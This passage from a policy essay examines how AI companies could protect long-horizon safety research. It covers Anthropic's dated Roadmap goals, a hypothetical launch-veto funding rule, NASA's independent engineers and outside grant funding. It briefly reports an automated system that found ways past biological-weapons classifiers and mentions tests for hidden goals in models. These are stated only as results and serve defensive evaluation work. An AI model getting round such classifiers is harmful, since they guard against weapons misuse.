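The Roadmap's goals are short-term. After Anthropic's update on 19 October 2026, five goals with target dates remained, all due within the next nine months (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists them by target date, along with three important goals that were no longer on the list.

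| Goal | Target date | Progress by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun by 2 April, with first results by 30 September |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
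| Find weaknesses in weapons classifiers better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks on its products with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
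| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Some of this work is research with an uncertain outcome. When Anthropic set the goal for testing its classifiers in February, it was only moderately confident of success. By October it had built an automated system that looked for ways past three generations of classifiers on eight questions about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of classifier and question, and took one or two days rather than the weeks or months people had needed. But the work took less than eight months and improved a safeguard that Anthropic already needed for its products.

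The moonshot projects were meant to be more adventurous, but even they had to produce a working answer to their main questions within six months. One project explored how Anthropic could work on isolated networks under extreme security. In May, the company postponed the project's first results by four and a half months so that staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it judged would make its systems safer sooner. That may have been right, and the company did complete a prototype by the new date. But slow research loses resources through reasonable decisions like this one to do more urgent work.

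Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It kept Claude's constitution public and made interpretability a regular part of its assessments, but it challenged its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. The Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although Anthropic still plans to keep the constitution up to date.

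Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happened, a five-year plan might soon be obsolete, which gives the company a reason for planning in months. But researchers would also need a way to check systems stronger than themselves much sooner, so the forecast is also a reason to begin that research now.

The Roadmap guarantees a public record. Anthropic has to discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The review doesn't cover results, so the reviewers could find that Anthropic had reported a missed goal correctly, but they couldn't make the company meet it. Anthropic can change any goal itself, although it has promised to try not to lower one just because it failed to reach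 it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi saw nothing in the Roadmap that seemed likely to constrain Anthropic in an important way. That is a fair description of the Roadmap's legal force, but the public knows about the postponed moonshot only because Anthropic had to explain the new date. If OpenAI had published quarterly compute goals for its Superalignment team, outsiders could have learned of the shortage months before the team closed, though they couldn't have ended the shortage.

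### Making research funding a condition of release

A launch veto could provide the enforcement that public goals lack. Before each release, an auditor would check whether the company had given its long-horizon programme everything it had promised for the period since the previous release. If it hadn't, the veto holder would block the launch until the company made up the difference. None of the five texts contains such a condition, so these details are hypothetical.

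Suppose Cedar adopts this rule and has delivered only 60 of the 100 units of compute it owed its programme since the last launch. Under its guarantee, it must provide the missing 40 units plus 50 percent of the shortfall, or 60 units in all. If it can free 10 units a day from other work, the launch waits six days. If a month's delay costs $200 million, six days cost about $40 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Cedar's executives would find it much cheaper to deliver the compute on time.

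The delay would also end automatically once Cedar had paid. A veto holder might hesitate to block a safe and useful model for months over a budget dispute, and if everyone expects the holder to give way, the condition is worthless. A delay of a few days, calculated by a formula, is easier to impose.

The danger is that the company does just enough to pass the audit. If Cedar promised 8 units a week, it would owe 104 over a 13-week quarter. It could provide nothing for 11 weeks and then 52 in each of the last two. The total would be correct, but nobody could have run a three-month experiment. A weekly minimum would prevent this.

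Other tricks are harder to stop, because an auditor can count staff and chips but can't easily judge whether a project is worth doing. Cedar could fill the 20 posts with people no other team wanted, or choose a topic unlikely to produce anything embarrassing. It could also relabel product research as long-horizon research.

Cedar could ask outside scientists to judge the research, but if they looked for results before every launch, the researchers would choose projects with quick results. The scientists would do better to judge whether the questions were important, whether the researchers were capable and whether managers had interfered. They might review the programme every two years, while the auditor checked its resources before each launch.

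The two decisions also have to stay separate. Executives who have paid for the research may feel that they have earned their launch, and a tired committee may agree. Funding should therefore be necessary for approval but never count as evidence that the model is safe. The condition would also need to cover extensive internal use, or a company could avoid the audit by using its best model only internally.

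How easily a company could abandon the rule depends on where it is written. Anthropic's board could remove it from the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's SSC can require "mitigation measures", but the agreement with California doesn't specify whether paying for research unrelated to the model would count. A law would be the hardest to undo. It could resemble New York's requirement to pay the regulator before operating a model, but a research condition would need a much larger penalty than New York's $1,000 a day.

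This design would have addressed Superalignment's problem most directly. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the same week that Jan Leike resigned. If a veto holder had been enforcing a funding condition, someone would have had to check the team's compute before that launch. The condition would have helped only if OpenAI had also defined its 20 percent compute commitment. If most of the compute wasn't due until the fourth year, the company could have passed the check while the team was short of compute.

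### NASA's independent engineers

Another design gives the people who review a launch their own budget. The best-known precedent comes from spaceflight. A piece of insulating foam damaged the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts.

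That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and costs also had too much control over its technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the engineering standards, decide on every exception to them, analyse hazards and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

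NASA followed much of this advice, though it changed the arrangement more than once. In 2003 it founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could examine a problem independently of the programme concerned. In 2005 it put its chief engineer in charge of an independent technical authority. The following year it reorganised that authority and gave more of its work to engineering managers at its field centres, who still didn't report to the programme managers.

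Independent reviewers could reach and record their own conclusion, but the head of the agency could still overrule them. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway. The two officials didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin judged the risk correctly.

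An AI company could copy this design by giving the SSC, for example, 40 evaluators and a budget that product managers couldn't cut. The committee would then depend less on briefings from the company whose models it reviews, and its evaluators could develop better tests between launches. But if the directors who controlled the budget also wanted the launch, they could weaken the committee by underfunding it.

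None of this would have given Superalignment its compute. The tasks that the Columbia board listed, from setting standards to checking launch readiness, all concerned a vehicle that was about to fly. Equivalent tasks at an AI company would be release-driven safety work. The recommendation would not have helped an engineer who wanted five years to invent a heat shield for a later spacecraft, even though that is also safety work.

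An independent office that handles both long-horizon research and launch reviews would need a separate budget for each, with a rule against moving money or staff from research to reviews. Otherwise, its head could still borrow long-horizon researchers for an urgent review.

NASA's history suggests that independent engineers don't protect long-term research. *Recapturing a Future for Space Exploration* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council, describes how NASA sharply cut its research in the life and physical sciences over the previous decade. The agency was strengthening its technical authority during the same period. The cuts had other causes, such as new plans for human spaceflight, but the independent engineers had neither the duty nor the power to prevent them.

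### Money held outside the company

Researchers can also work with money that the company doesn't control. The largest potential source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it held about 26 percent of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. That month it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to protect society from the risks of AI.

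The announcement didn't divide the money between the two purposes. If 1 percent went to long-horizon safety research, that $250 million would fund 12 programmes like the $20 million one in the earlier funding example. But "resilience" is as broad a term as "safety" and could equally mean better cybersecurity for hospitals or tests for current models, so the commitment doesn't guarantee any money for long-horizon research.

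The foundation is also not fully independent of the company, because most of its directors sit on the corporation's board. These directors could favour research that helps OpenAI's next product, or avoid research that might embarrass the company. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, so a crisis that made safety research more urgent could reduce the money available for it.

Independent grant programmes are smaller but often more directly focused on long-horizon AI safety research. In December 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI, while its Superalignment team was short of compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, announced in 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through one call for proposals. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project,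 a £15 million fund with international partners that offered grants of up to £1 million.

Together these three programmes total about $70 million, while Anthropic's safety work may have used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. The comparison is loose because the grants also pay salaries and Anthropic's figure includes release-driven work. Still, it suggests that outside funders would have to give far more to replace what companies can spend on experiments.

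At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a £1 million grant (about $1.3 million) would rent about 60 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries. A frontier developer has the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s. California's SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could help university researchers. But that part of the law takes effect only if the state legislature funds it, and a 14-member group must first report on how to build the cluster and what it would cost.

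One clear advantage of outside funding is that an AI company can't take it back to meet a launch date. If the researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked at a university on five-year grants, OpenAI couldn't have disbanded them. The funder could still refuse to renew a grant, and companies could still hire away the best researchers.

The main weakness is access to models. Theoretical work may not need a model, and many experiments work on small models or on models that anyone can download. But a method for checking stronger systems has to work on the strongest ones, and companies use those internally before outsiders can try them. Customers who pay for a released model usually see only its answers and can't inspect its internal activity or train altered versions to find out whether a test detects hidden goals.

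OpenAI has agreed to give its four outside assessors deeper access, although their assignments concern its current systems. Anthropic's proposal on evaluators, due on 15 December, will cover how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Long-horizon researchers outside the companies also need funding, access and independence, and for longer than evaluators do. A five-year grant would have to come with an agreement giving its researchers access to each new model for all five years, because a company that can't cut their pay could still stop their experiments by closing their accounts.
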